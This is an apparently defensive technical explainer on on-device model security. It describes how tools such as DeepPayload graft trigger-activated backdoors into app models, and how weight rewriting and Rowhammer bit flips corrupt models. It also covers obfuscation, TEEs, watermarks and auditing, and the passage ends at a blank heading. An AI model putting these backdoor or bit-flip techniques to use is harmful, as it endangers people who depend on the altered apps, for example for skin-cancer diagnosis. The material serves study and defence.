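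The attack tool converts the model file into a graph and finds its input and output. It then adds a second path between them, where a small network called the trigger detector estimates the probability g that the picture contains the trigger. A final step uses g to choose between the model's own output f and the attacker's output t. The tool gives the new output the old one's name, so the app reads it without changes to its code.

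Neural networks have no "if" statement, so DeepPayload makes the choice with arithmetic. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$c = \operatorname{sign}(\max(0,\ g - 0.5)), \qquad \text{output} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

If g is 0.9, c is 1 and the app receives t. If g is 0.2, c is 0 and the app receives f. In an app that checks skin for melanoma, f might be a score of 0.95 and t a score of 0.01.

The attacker can train the detector without seeing the target model. Li and colleagues took five photos of each trigger and pasted them into 13,394 public images at varying sizes, angles and brightness. They tested the detector on pictures taken by 30 people. It found an alert icon on a phone screen in 89.3% of the pictures that contained one, a face mask in 73.2% and a handwritten letter T in 58.1%. The 93.5% success rate in the paper's abstract is the overall accuracy for the alert icon, measured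 on pictures with and without the icon.

In five well-known image networks, the extra branch lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points because the detector sometimes reported a trigger that wasn't there. The branch added at most 1.3 milliseconds per picture.

The researchers also tried to replace the models in 116 Android apps.

| Result | Apps |
|---|---|
| App ran normally with the altered model | 54 |
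| App had protection against repackaging | 34 |
| Tool could not read the model | 18 |
| Model did not take colour images | 8 |
| Model used an unsupported number format | 2 |

The last three rows reflect limits of the prototype, which an attacker could overcome with more work. A success means only that the app did not crash. The 54 successes included a skin-cancer detector with more than 5,000 downloads. Li and colleagues describe the backdoor working in three apps. One read a stop sign with a sticker as a no-stopping sign, another identified a person holding the trigger as someone else, and the third read a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

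VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, found nothing wrong with the altered apps. Li and colleagues had expected this, because such programs mostly examine code and the attack changes only the model. *MalModel* (2025) presents an attack that hides malicious software in the model itself. The paper reports that this worked on 41% of apps with on-device models, and VirusTotal again detected nothing.

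The attack that Li and colleagues tested affects other users only if they install the repackaged app. Android accepts an update only if its signature matches the installed app's, so an attacker without the developer's key has to persuade people to install a separate version. Li and colleagues mention two other routes, which they did not test at scale. An attacker could intercept a model that the app downloads, or use a malicious app to overwrite a model in shared storage.

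Sometimes the phone's owner has a reason to alter the model. The 54 apps included a parental-control app, an attendance checker and an app that confirms a patient has taken medication. Someone who wants to fool one of these apps only needs to change the copy on their own phone.

### Rewriting selected weights

Anyone who opens the model's graph can see an added branch. TYPHON, a 2026 method, changes selected weights and leaves the graph as it is. Software for running models on phones generally treats them as read-only and can't train them. TYPHON therefore rebuilds the model in an editable form and calculates the new weights without training, according to Huang and colleagues. The new weights can lower the model's accuracy or add a backdoor that doesn't affect its output on ordinary inputs.

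The toy network shows how an attacker can calculate such a change. For inputs of 1 and 0.2, A is 2.4 and B is 1.4, so the score is 2.4 − 2 × 1.4 = −0.4 (harmless). If the attacker changes B's weight in the score from −2 to −1.4, the score becomes 2.4 − 1.4 × 1.4 = 0.44 (suspicious). For inputs of 1 and −0.6, B is zero, so the score stays at 0.8.

Each weight in a real network affects many inputs, and in their 2026 survey Huang and colleagues consider finding the right weights the main obstacle. They call TYPHON, work that Huang also led, the first practical attack of its kind, but they give no success rates for it. Some indirect evidence that the approach works on real products comes from *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used a similar method to add watermarks. Huang and colleagues report in the survey that this succeeded in 327 of 403 apps.

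An attacker could distribute the altered weights in a repackaged app or write them directly to a compromised device. Someone with full control of the device could instead change the diagnosis on the screen, so the main reasons to alter the weights are that the change is harder to notice and persists after the attacker loses access.

### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can sometimes change a model without permission to write to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charge, which they refresh at regular intervals. Reading one row of memory repeatedly and very rapidly can drain charge from neighbouring rows, flipping some of their bits before the next refresh. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let one program change another program's data on the same machine.

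The effect of flipping a bit depends on how the model stores its weights. In the 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes a weight of 0.75 to about 2.6 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit integer, the worst flip changes 38 to −90, so with a scale of 0.02 the weight changes from 0.76 to −1.80. Quantised models are therefore less affected by isolated flips. *DeepHammer* (2020) needed several flips to ruin a quantised model, whereas Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, put a backdoor into an unquantised model with a single flip.

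Most earlier attacks of this kind also required the attacker to know the weights. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) shows how to avoid this requirement by attacking the code of compiled models.

Compiling a model turns its graph into loops, comparisons and memory addresses, and one flipped bit can change any of these. In one case, a flip made a comparison use the wrong value, which was always very large, so the program skipped an operator's calculations. In another, a flip made the program store its results two bytes away from the correct address, so the next operator read pieces of neighbouring numbers as one enormous value. Quantisation doesn't prevent these errors because it only limits how far a flip can change a weight.

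Networks with the same design compile to the same code, whatever their weights. Chen and colleagues used this to find vulnerable bits without knowing the target's weights. They trained ten copies of the design on random noise, compiled them, and looked for bits that ruined all ten when flipped. About 70% of these bits also ruined the target, compared with about 2% of bits chosen at random.

Across 16 compiled programs, the researchers found an average of 16,599 bits that could each ruin the model if flipped. They then attacked nine of the programs in real memory, five times each. On average, 1.4 bit flips reduced the model's accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. The quantised models needed 1.4 to 1.6 flips. All these attacks used one processor and one memory module, so the number of flips needed could be quite different on other hardware.

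The attack's effects are easy to see, although Chen and colleagues call it stealthy because it changes so few bits. In one digit-recognition program, 7,699 of the 9,803 vulnerable bits made the network favour the digit 1, a fault that a few test pictures would reveal. A product that nobody tests could still give wrong answers for some time.

The attack works only if the attacker can run a program on the same machine as the model and that machine's memory is vulnerable. Chen and colleagues consider a cloud service whose customers share hardware. Memory with error correction lowers the risk without removing it, and some embedded devices don't support it. The change is temporary, since reloading the model's program from storage restores the original bits.

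### What signatures and hashes can stop

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If an app stores the correct hash of its model, it can calculate the hash again before loading the file and refuse to run if the two differ. A package signature covers the whole app.

| Where the altered model is | Package signature | Hash check by the app |
|---|---|---|
| In a fake update to an installed app | Stops it | Not needed |
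| In an app that the attacker has signed | Does not stop it | Stops it unless the attacker removes the check |
| In a download after installation | Does not cover it | Stops it if the correct hash comes from a trusted source |
| On a device the attacker controls | May not stop it | Stops it unless the attacker disables the check |
| In memory, after loading | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

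An attacker who repackages an app controls all its code, including any check that the app runs on itself. Protection against repackaging stopped DeepPayload, an automated tool, in 34 apps, but DeepPayload did not try to remove it. A person who studied one app might be able to remove the protection. Huang and colleagues see the same weakness in MMGuard, a defence that ties a model to its app and checks the model's hash, because the checking code runs on the user's device.

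The developer has to sign downloaded models separately, as Google does for Chrome. The app also needs to check the file each time it loads the model, because another program could change the file after the download.

Repeating a check while the model runs can catch some bit flips, but the defences that Chen and colleagues reviewed look for changes in the weights, so they miss changes in the code. A compiled check could also be attacked. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) cites a later defence, BitShield, which was designed for compiled models.

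A signature or hash doesn't show whether a model is safe. If someone adds a backdoor before the developer signs the product, every later signature or hash check will pass.

### Separate files and compiled programs

Compilation makes deliberate changes harder, but it also makes them harder to find.

| | Separate model file | Compiled model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a branch | Edit the graph and save the file | Decompile and recompile the model, or patch its machine code |
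| Rewriting chosen weights | Find them through the graph | First recover their order and purpose |
| Ruining the model with one bit | Possible with some weights | Possible with many bits of code as well |
| Finding a change with the original at hand | Compare hashes | Compare hashes of the program and any separate weights |
| Finding a change without the original | Inspect the graph and test the model | Test the program, or decompile it first |

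A specific backdoor is easier to add when the model is stored as a separate file. The format is usually documented, and DeepPayload needed no manual work for each app. A documented format also helps inspectors. Li and colleagues suggest scanning models for unusual structures, and a second path from input to output should stand out. Rewritten weights are harder to spot because the graph looks normal, so an inspector without the original model has to rely on tests, which may never include the trigger.

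Compiling a model does little to protect it from someone who only wants to break it, and it adds new targets in the code. An inspector who compares only the weights would miss a change to that code. Such a change is especially easy to miss with the Glow compiler, which stores the weights in a separate file, because that file's hash can be correct even if someone has altered an instruction in the program that uses it.

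## Protecting deployed weights

A phone that runs the toy network has to produce a score of 0.8 for inputs 1 and −0.6. The developer can encrypt the six weights or hide them in program code, but the phone still needs the information in them to calculate the score. In their survey, Huang and colleagues treat this as the basic limit of obfuscation, because the app has to reconstruct whatever a tool hides in the stored model when it runs the model. Encrypting the file, for example, protects the weights only until the app decrypts them.

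Most defences therefore try to make the weights harder to recognise at that point, or move the calculation into hardware that the phone's owner can't inspect. Many aim to prevent theft. In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no defence papers on adversarial attacks, which alter inputs to fool a model, although about a third of the attack papers were about them.

### Obfuscating the model file

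*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that rewrites .tflite models so that they still work but are hard to read. It gives every operator its own meaningless name, such as "Tozwyu" for one convolution. Across ten test models, the 510 operators had 50 names before rewriting and 510 after. The tool also moves the weights from the model file into the runtime's code, lists false dimensions, and adds connections and layers that do nothing. The developer ships a modified runtime that ignores the false parts.

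The rewritten models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs and took about 1% longer to run. Memory use rose by about 20% on average, but the percentage was higher for small models because most models needed an extra 10 to 18 MB regardless of size. A small fruit-recognition model, for example, went from 18.8 MB to 30.1 MB, an increase of 60%. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes, but the runtime software grew by more than that saved, so total storage rose by 3.2 to 59.8 MB.

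The extra layers should also hide which public model a network is based on. Before obfuscation, a skin-cancer model from an Android app had a structural similarity of 0.99 to the public network MobileNet, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 30 added connections and 30 added layers, the average similarity between a model and its obfuscated version was 0.67, but it was 0.92 for MiDaS, the largest of the ten models.

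Some of the same researchers soon defeated this protection with a tool called DLModelExplorer, described in *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The tool relies on the fact that even a meaningless operator name has to lead the runtime to the right routine. It adds code that copies an operator's weights at the point where the runtime prepares them. To find false layers, it replaces one operator at a time with a routine that passes its input on unchanged. If the model's answer stays the same, the layer is false. The attack took 5 to 20 minutes per model and recovered 98.76% of the weights.

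### Weights that stay wrong

DynaMO, the defence in the same paper, leaves some of the weights wrong even while the model runs. It multiplies the weights of one layer by a random factor and divides those of a later layer by the same factor.

In the toy network, DynaMO could, for example, halve neuron A's two input weights and double A's weight in the score, which leaves every score unchanged. The stored weights become 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, −2, and for the inputs 1 and −0.6, A is 0.4 instead of 0.8 while the model runs. No separate step restores the original weights, so an attacker has no such step to intercept.

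The two layers don't have to be adjacent, and one of them can be an added layer. An added layer used this way affects the model's output, so DLModelExplorer's replacement test no longer exposes it.

The factor has to be below 1 when a network caps its values. Many neural networks on phones use a version of ReLU that lowers anything above 6 to 6. Doubling a value of 4 gives 8, which the cap lowers to 6, and halving that afterwards gives 3 instead of 4. Halving first avoids this, as long as the network applies the cap again after restoring the value.

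The table gives averages for ten models.

| | Original | ModelObfuscator | With DynaMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights recovered by DLModelExplorer | | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Operators correctly classed as real or added | | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Memory | 58.4 MB | 72.8 MB | 74.8 MB |
| Time for 1,000 inputs on a phone | 73.9 s | 74.3 s | 74.8 s |

DynaMO's models need 28.1% more memory than the originals. Most of this comes from ModelObfuscator, which DynaMO builds on, and the coupling adds only 2 MB.

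The recovery rate counts a weight only if it matches the original, which makes the defence look stronger against copying than it probably is. Three of the toy network's six weights have changed, so a thief who copied all six would have a recovery rate of 50%, even though the copy gives the right score for every input. Likewise, someone who copied every layer of a DynaMO model, including the added ones, should have a functionally equivalent model. DynaMO could hinder an attacker who needs the original weights or the real structure, but it does much less against someone who just wants to use the model. Zhou and colleagues also warn that it may not help against side channels, because an obfuscated model uses the device's resources much as the original does.

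### Generated code in place of a model file

*Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) presents CustomDLCoder, a tool that replaces an app's model file with a C++ program. The tool reads a .tflite model and finds the TensorFlow Lite source code for each of its operators. This code includes versions for different processors and number formats, and the tool keeps only the version the model will use. It then combines the code into a program, which the developer compiles into the app. Some settings depend on the device and are missing from the model file, so the tool tries plausible combinations until the program's output matches the original model's.

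Unlike most defences, this one saves time and memory, because the program doesn't have to read a model file and choose routines. Across 11 models, including the small language model GPT-2, it cut the time per input by 24.3% on a phone and 21.8% on a desktop computer. Memory use fell by 36.0% on the phone and 68.8% on the desktop. One network, PoseNet, became slightly slower on the phone, taking 44.0 milliseconds instead of 42.7.

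A tool that searches apps for traces of machine learning found all 11 models as .tflite files, even after ModelObfuscator had rewritten them, but found none of the generated programs. The programs are therefore well protected against automated searches for model files. However, they are still compiled models, and a decompiler that observes a running program could in principle recover its operators and weights too. Zhou and colleagues suggest scrambling the generated code as well, which ordinary software tools can do.

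### Binding a model to its app

MMGuard is designed to make a copied model useless outside its own app. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, it alters some of the stored weights and adds network branches that use a key to correct those weights. The key depends on information about the owner and the app's signature.

In a simplified version, the developer could store neuron B's first weight as 6 instead of 1 and have the network calculate

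$$B = \max(0,\ (6-k)\,x_1 + 2x_2)$$

The genuine app supplies k = 5. For the inputs 1 and −0.6, B is then 0 and the score is 0.8, as before. If someone copies the model and runs it with k = 0, B is 4.8 and the score is 0.8 − 2 × 4.8 = −8.8, so the model labels the suspicious lesion harmless. If someone repackages the app and signs it themselves, the new signature should produce the wrong key.

MMGuard automatically protected 37 of 43 apps, and most of the failures involved models or operators it didn't support. Starting the model took 449 milliseconds longer on average, an increase of 50–69%. This is probably tolerable for a camera app that loads its model once.

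The key calculation runs on the user's device, so it has the same weakness as MMGuard's hash check. Binding also doesn't stop DeMistify, which runs a model through the model's own app.

### Running the model in isolated hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a device. Other software, including the operating system, should be unable to read its memory. On many phones it relies on TrustZone, a technology from the chip designer Arm. The weights still have to be brought together, but a TEE lets this happen where the phone's owner can't easily see them.

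| Arrangement | What software outside the TEE can see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model inside | Encrypted weights | Fitting the model into limited memory |
| Sensitive parts inside | The remaining weights | Hiding parts that an attacker can't reconstruct |
| Disguised weights outside | Altered weights | Finding a disguise that is both strong and cheap |

The simplest way to protect the weights is to run the whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), but a TEE usually has little memory. T-Slices cuts each layer into pieces small enough to fit and loads them one after another, keeping the other pieces encrypted outside the TEE.

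Language models are much larger and need the phone's neural accelerator to run at a reasonable speed. TZ-LLM loads the weights into protected memory in stages and gives the TEE its own small accelerator driver. It took 5.2–28.3% longer to produce the first token and 1.3–4.9% longer to produce later tokens than the same model running outside the TEE.

Keeping only part of the model inside the protected environment takes fewer resources. NNSplitter, for example, needs to protect only 0.002% of the weights to lower the accuracy of the exposed remainder to 10%. In a network with 11 million weights, that would be about 220.

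A secret this small may be easy to reconstruct. Suppose a phone keeps only the toy network's last two weights, p and q, in its TEE. An attacker can read the other four, choose inputs and see the scores. For the inputs 1 and −0.6, A is 0.8, B is 0 and the score is 0.8, so p must be 1. For the inputs 1 and 0.2, A is 2.4, B is 1.4 and the score is −0.4, so q must be −2. Real networks contain more hidden weights and may return only labels, but an attacker can also retrain the missing part with labelled examples.

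TEESlice reduces this risk by dividing the model before training. The part outside the TEE comes from a public model, and the developer's private training affects only small pieces that run inside it. The exposed weights should reveal little that an attacker couldn't already download. TensorShield instead examines a finished model to find the weights that matter most. It protected the model nearly as well as running all of it in a TEE, and ran up to 25 times as fast as earlier TEE methods. It first needed a one-off analysis of the hardware, which took between 23 and 85 minutes.

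For quantised models, TSQP keeps the scale factors inside the trusted execution environment while the rest of the phone multiplies the 8-bit integers. Hiding only the scales would probably be weak protection, because *NeuroDeX* estimated unknown scales from a program's outputs. TSQP also alters the exposed weights so that they resemble public models' weights less.

Few developers can easily use these protections. Huang and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted system for running models in a TEE without special work by the developer. Such a system would have to support many model formats, operators and accelerators.

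### Disguised weights on a fast processor

The third arrangement sends most of the calculation to a GPU outside the TEE, but disguises the weights first. The toy network's first layer is small enough to show how. Its four weights form a matrix W, with one row for A and one for B. The TEE multiplies the first row by 3 and the second by 5, then swaps them:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\rightarrow\quad D=\begin{pmatrix}5&10\\6&6\end{pmatrix}$$

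The GPU receives only D. For the inputs 1 and −0.6, it returns 5 − 6 = −1 and 6 − 3.6 = 2.4. The TEE divides these by 5 and 3 to get −0.2 and 0.8, and swaps them back. After ReLU, A is 0.8 and B is 0, exactly as in the original network. The TEE does only two divisions and leaves all the multiplications to the GPU, which saves the TEE a great deal of computation when the matrix is large.

This disguise is hard to remove without knowing something about the original weights. But developers often start from a public model and adjust it, which changes most of the weights only slightly. ArrowMatch, an attack on protected language models, uses this similarity by comparing the directions of the disguised rows with those in the public model. The comparison works because multiplying a row by a positive number changes its length but not its direction.

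Suppose the public model has the rows (2.1, 1.9) and (0.9, 2.1). Drawn as arrows, they point at angles of 42.1° and 66.8°.

| Disguised row | Angle | Difference from (2.1, 1.9) | Difference from (0.9, 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 | 63.4° | 21.3° | 3.4° |
| 6, 6 | 45.0° | 2.9° | 21.8° |

The attacker recovers the original row order from the closest matches. Dividing the length of each disguised row by the length of its match gives factors of 4.89 and 3.00, close to the true 5 and 3. The attacker then estimates the private rows as (2.00, 2.00) and (1.02, 2.04). These estimates are closer to the real weights than the public model's weights were.

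Matching should be even more reliable in a real language model, because each row of its weights contains thousands of numbers. In so many dimensions, two unrelated rows are almost always nearly at right angles, so a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The paper that introduced ArrowMatch also presents a defence, ARROWCLOAK, which randomly changes the rows' directions. A simple way to change a row's direction is to add a secret row to it. Adding (−5, 1) to A's row gives (−3, 3), which points at 135° and resembles neither public row. The GPU now returns −4.8 for A. The TEE calculates the secret row's contribution, −5.6, and subtracts it to get 0.8. If every row has its own unrelated secret, this correction takes almost as much computation as the original multiplication, so a practical scheme needs secrets whose contributions can be calculated faster.

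According to the survey, ARROWCLOAK increased the difference in direction between private and public weights more than 900-fold and improved protection by a factor of 6.5. It added about 46% overhead compared with the same arrangement without a disguise, and the corrections inside the TEE took 40.7% of the running time. These results show that ARROWCLOAK resists the attack its designers had in mind. Since ArrowMatch broke earlier disguises by using information they left in place, independent attempts to break ARROWCLOAK would be a more convincing test.

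### Confidential computing on servers

A company that runs its model on rented servers faces a similar problem, because the data centre's staff control the machines. Confidential computing extends the idea of a TEE to a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a server with others. The processor encrypts what the virtual machine writes to memory, so the data centre's software can't read it. Some NVIDIA GPUs similarly protect the data they process.

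The owner of the weights also needs to know that a remote server has this protection. The processor therefore produces an attestation, a signed statement about the software it has loaded. The owner's system checks the signature and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that require physical access to a server and place a device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, worked on the newer DDR5 with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

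WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way the processors encrypt memory. To save time, the processors always turn the same value at the same address into the same encrypted value. An observer who sees 9F, then 3C, then 9F again at one address knows that the first value has returned, without knowing what it is. The researchers recovered attestation keys by studying such patterns while a processor signed data.

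A stolen attestation key is more useful to a thief than a brief look at the memory, because the thief can use the key to sign a false statement that an unprotected computer is protected. If the owner's system accepts the statement, it sends the decryption key to the thief, who can then read the weights without special equipment.

Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of their protections, so the owner of the weights still has to trust everyone who can open the server. Confidential computing remains useful against intruders who break in over the network and administrators without physical access to the machine.

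### Watermarks

A watermark can help a model's owner recognise a copy, but it doesn't prevent copying. THEMIS, the tool that marked 327 of 403 Android apps, uses a backdoor as the watermark, with a secret trigger such as a small square. The owner can test a suspicious app without access to its weights by showing it pictures that contain the trigger.

Huang and colleagues designed THEMIS for app stores, which would use it to watermark developers' models and would keep a list of triggers and expected answers. The store first has to extract the model, much as a thief would. THEMIS extracted 19 of the 21 encrypted models in the sample, while the method of Sun and colleagues extracted seven. The apps that THEMIS could not watermark had protection against repackaging or used unknown decryption functions.

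The tool's main method changes only one layer, usually the last. It runs pictures with the trigger through the network and collects the numbers X that reach this layer. It also collects the resulting scores and swaps the score of the right label with that of the watermark label. If T′ stands for the swapped scores and b for the layer's biases, the new weights are

$$W' = X^{+}(T' - b)$$

Here X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, which gives the closest solution when no exact one exists. The method needs no training.

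THEMIS needs suitable images. If an app has no list of labels, THEMIS has to make its own test set from a public collection of AI-generated images. The table shows the results for three image networks on four datasets.

| Pictures available | Trigger worked | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Many | 92.6–98.8% | 0.9 points |
| A tenth as many | 86.6–95.0% | 6.7 points |
| None, labels missing | 80.1–89.6% | 12.8 points |

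Watermarking reduced accuracy most in a traffic-sign network, which fell 12.76 percentage points, from 88.06% to 75.30%. Few developers would accept that loss for a watermark, but the loss is small when there are plenty of pictures.

Marking a model this way also creates a safety risk. In a skin-cancer app that the researchers marked, the trigger made the model label a melanoma as something else, such as a harmless mole. This causes no trouble as long as the trigger stays secret and never appears by accident, but it is still a deliberate fault in a medical product. An inspector who searches for backdoors would have good reason to object.

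THEMIS reports a match if the trigger works at least 40% of the time. The researchers chose this threshold after testing 100 marked and 100 unmarked models, and the unmarked ones stayed well below it. But a test of 100 unmarked models can't rule out a false-match rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a store that checks thousands of apps could get dozens of false matches.

A thief may convert the copy to another format before using it. The watermark should survive, because the converted model performs nearly the same calculation. In the one test of this, the researchers converted a PyTorch Mobile model to .tflite, marked it and converted it back, and the trigger still worked. But in the survey, Huang and colleagues warn that conversion, encryption or changes to the app around the model can disrupt the watermark. For example, an app that crops each picture might remove the trigger, and one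 that shows only "see a doctor" hides the label the owner is looking for.

If the trigger still works after conversion, this is strong evidence that the copy comes from the marked model, provided the owner registered the trigger before the dispute. It doesn't show that the weights are unchanged, and it may not show that anyone copied the file, because the watermark also survived three attacks in which an imitator trained a new model on the marked model's answers. If the trigger fails, the model could be unrelated or a stolen copy that has lost its mark.

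## Auditing a model inside a product

To tell a hospital whether it can rely on a skin-lesion app, an audit has to answer four questions: which models the app contains, whether the model on the phone is the one somebody evaluated, how that model behaves, and what the rest of the app does with its output. A good answer to one doesn't make up for a missing answer to another. For example, a careful evaluation is of little use if the developer has since replaced the network.

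### Listing the models

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. The two most common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe machine-learning models, and a list that includes them is often called an AI bill of materials. The standards body Ecma (2025) adopted a version of CycloneDX that explicitly covers models. A sample entry in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a text-to-speech model and names the older phoneme model it is built on. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, buyers can use records like this to search for the products built on it.

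An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) may leave the model out. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency published with 17 partner organisations in July 2026, allows an SBOM to exclude non-code files. A supplier could take this as permission to list the TensorFlow Lite runtime but not the .tflite model file it loads. CISA acknowledges that AI software may need extra entries but doesn't define them in this document.

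The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had proposed such entries in May. The group recommends recording the model's name, version, producer, ancestry, architecture and hash, along with information about training data, input preprocessing and the software that runs the model. The guidance is voluntary, and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, writes in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the guidance to change as the technology develops.

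Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum. They also consider some of the list's entries too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently, including the one for a model's input and output properties, which is very important to auditors. A company could plausibly answer "Colour image, 640 × 640", which leaves out the scaling constants and the colour order.

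Existing AI bills of materials have large gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined 97,940 bills generated for models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nearly all contained basic identifying fields, but most lacked meaningful descriptions and governance information, and only 13.5% referred to a paper. These bills describe public models, so they don't show how well companies document the models in their products.

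*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a field test with more encouraging results. In 2024, a team at a large software company compared a proposed format with the company's own checklists. The format covered everything on the developers' checklist and could supply 60% of the fields in existing model cards, which are short descriptions that developers publish with their models. The team didn't test whether suppliers would fill in the format truthfully.

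A supplier can sign a false or incomplete bill of materials. CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to find unlisted components. An auditor can also search the package for model files and runtimes, but faces the same difficulties as an outsider trying to copy a model.

The auditor also has to look beyond the package, because an app may download a model after installation or, like some of Chrome's AI features, use a model on a server. To find these models, the auditor needs to use each feature while watching what the app stores and which servers it contacts. Even then, the auditor could miss a model that the app downloads only in certain countries or on certain phones.

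### Why the hashes don't match

Suppose the hospital has an evaluation report that gives the hash of the tested model. If the evaluators tested the developer's training checkpoint, that hash can't match the hash of the file in the app, because export and quantisation change the stored bytes, and changing even one byte changes the hash.

The G7 guidance allows the hash in a bill of materials to cover the weights, the model file or another related file, and lets the author enter "unknown" if they don't have the file. An auditor who finds a mismatch therefore first has to check whether the two hashes cover the same kind of file.

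A signed build record can connect the files. For each step, the build system records the input's hash, the tool and its settings, and the output's hash. The hashes in this example are shortened to four characters.

| Step | Input hash | Tool | Output hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantise the checkpoint | 4e1a | Converter, version 2.1 | 9b70 |
| Compile the model | 9b70 | Compiler, version 0.9 | c2d5 |
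| Package the app | c2d5 | Build script, version 14 | 71fe |

If the evaluators tested 4e1a and the hospital received 71fe, the record links the two. The auditor still has to trust the build system, because someone who controls it could sign a false record. A faulty converter could also damage the model even if the record is correct. The strongest check is to repeat the steps and see whether they produce the same bytes. This doesn't always work, because some compilers choose routines by measuring their speed and can choose differently from one run to the next.

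A build record describes how the developer made a file, but not what a particular device is running. Attestation can show this. The auditor sends the device a random number, and the hardware signs a statement containing that number and the hash of the software it has loaded. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old statement.

An attestation covers only what the hardware measured. If the hardware hashes a program that then loads weights from a separate file, someone could replace the weights without changing the attested hash. The program therefore has to check the weights and any adapters. The signing key also has to stay secret, and the physical attacks on server processors showed that it may not.

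### Testing whether two models agree

Without a build record, an auditor can give the reference model and the product the same inputs and compare their answers. Suppose the two give the same label for 3,000 inputs chosen independently at random. If they really disagree on a proportion p of such inputs, the probability of seeing no disagreement is

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

| True disagreement rate | Chance of seeing none in 3,000 inputs |
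|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% |

If the disagreement rate were above 0.1%, the test would have less than a 5% chance of finding no disagreements. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit after n inputs without a disagreement is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 inputs.

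The limit applies only to the kind of input the auditor used. If the inputs are random pixels, even two very different networks may agree by classifying them all as harmless. Photographs of skin are a better test, preferably with many borderline cases.

Testing a model on even good photographs reveals almost nothing about a rare trigger. Suppose a backdoor switches on when four particular 8-bit values in the picture match the ones the attacker chose. A random input has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of containing this combination, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. The chance that at least one of 3,000 random inputs contains it is about 1 in 1.4 million.

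Quantising a model rounds its weights, so a quantised product will usually disagree with its original on some inputs. If the auditor finds 12 disagreements in 3,000, the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 0.7%, but the auditor can't tell from this rate alone whether rounding caused the disagreements or the developer installed a different model. To estimate the effect of rounding, the auditor can quantise the reference model and count how often it disagrees with the unrounded version. Rounding should mostly affect close decisions, so confident disagreements, such as one model giving 99% melanoma and the other 99% harmless, would be a reason to investigate further.

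### Restoring gradients

An auditor also wants to know how easily a model fails. Gradients help because they show how a small change in each input would affect the output. In the toy network, inputs of 1 and −0.6 give a score of 0.8, and the gradient is 2 for each input. As expected from the gradients, lowering each input by 0.2 lowers the score by 0.8 to zero, and the network then classifies the lesion as harmless.

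Without access to gradients, the auditor can estimate each slope by changing one input at a time and running the model again. This takes two extra runs for the toy network. SkinLearn's network receives 1,228,800 numbers, so it would take more than a million runs per picture. More efficient methods require fewer runs, but using gradients is still much faster.

Phone runtimes usually don't calculate gradients because an app only needs the model's answer. Quantisation is another difficulty because an output rounded to a whole number stays the same as the input changes slightly and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

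Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, built a tool called REOM to solve this. It converts a .tflite model to ONNX and then to PyTorch, which can calculate gradients. They collected 244 models from Android apps and found that existing tools could convert only 16. REOM converted 226 by making three kinds of repair:

- It replaces stored integers with ordinary decimals and removes the operator that did this conversion in the original model.
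- It rewrites operators that PyTorch can't handle as simpler ones. A quantisation operator becomes a division, an addition and a limit on the range. The new version leaves out the rounding to whole numbers, which is presumably why gradients can pass through it.
- For a custom or outdated operator, it looks for a standard one with a similar name, runs both on 100 random inputs, and accepts the replacement if the outputs are close enough.

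The last repair was the least successful, working for only 6 of the 24 models with such operators. The other 18 account for all of REOM's failures. Zhou and colleagues could have converted every model by accepting any replacement regardless of its output, but the results would have been useless.

Most converted models closely matched the originals. On random inputs, the average difference was usually less than 0.1% of the output's range, though it was larger for some models. The researchers also compared the accuracy of nine image classifiers before and after conversion. A skin-cancer model fell from 80.60% to 80.51%, and the largest drop, in a model for cassava diseases, was 1.36 percentage points.

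Gradients made the attacks much more successful. Earlier attacks on phone models used a substitute model to design altered pictures, which fooled the original model 10.23% of the time. With REOM the rate was 89.03%, even though the alterations were a hundred times smaller. A developer who tests only with substitutes could therefore greatly overestimate a model's resistance to attack.

An auditor should still try each altered picture on the original product. The converted model isn't identical to the original, so a failure may come from the conversion. The product might also crop or compress the picture in a way that removes the alteration.

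### How much access auditors need

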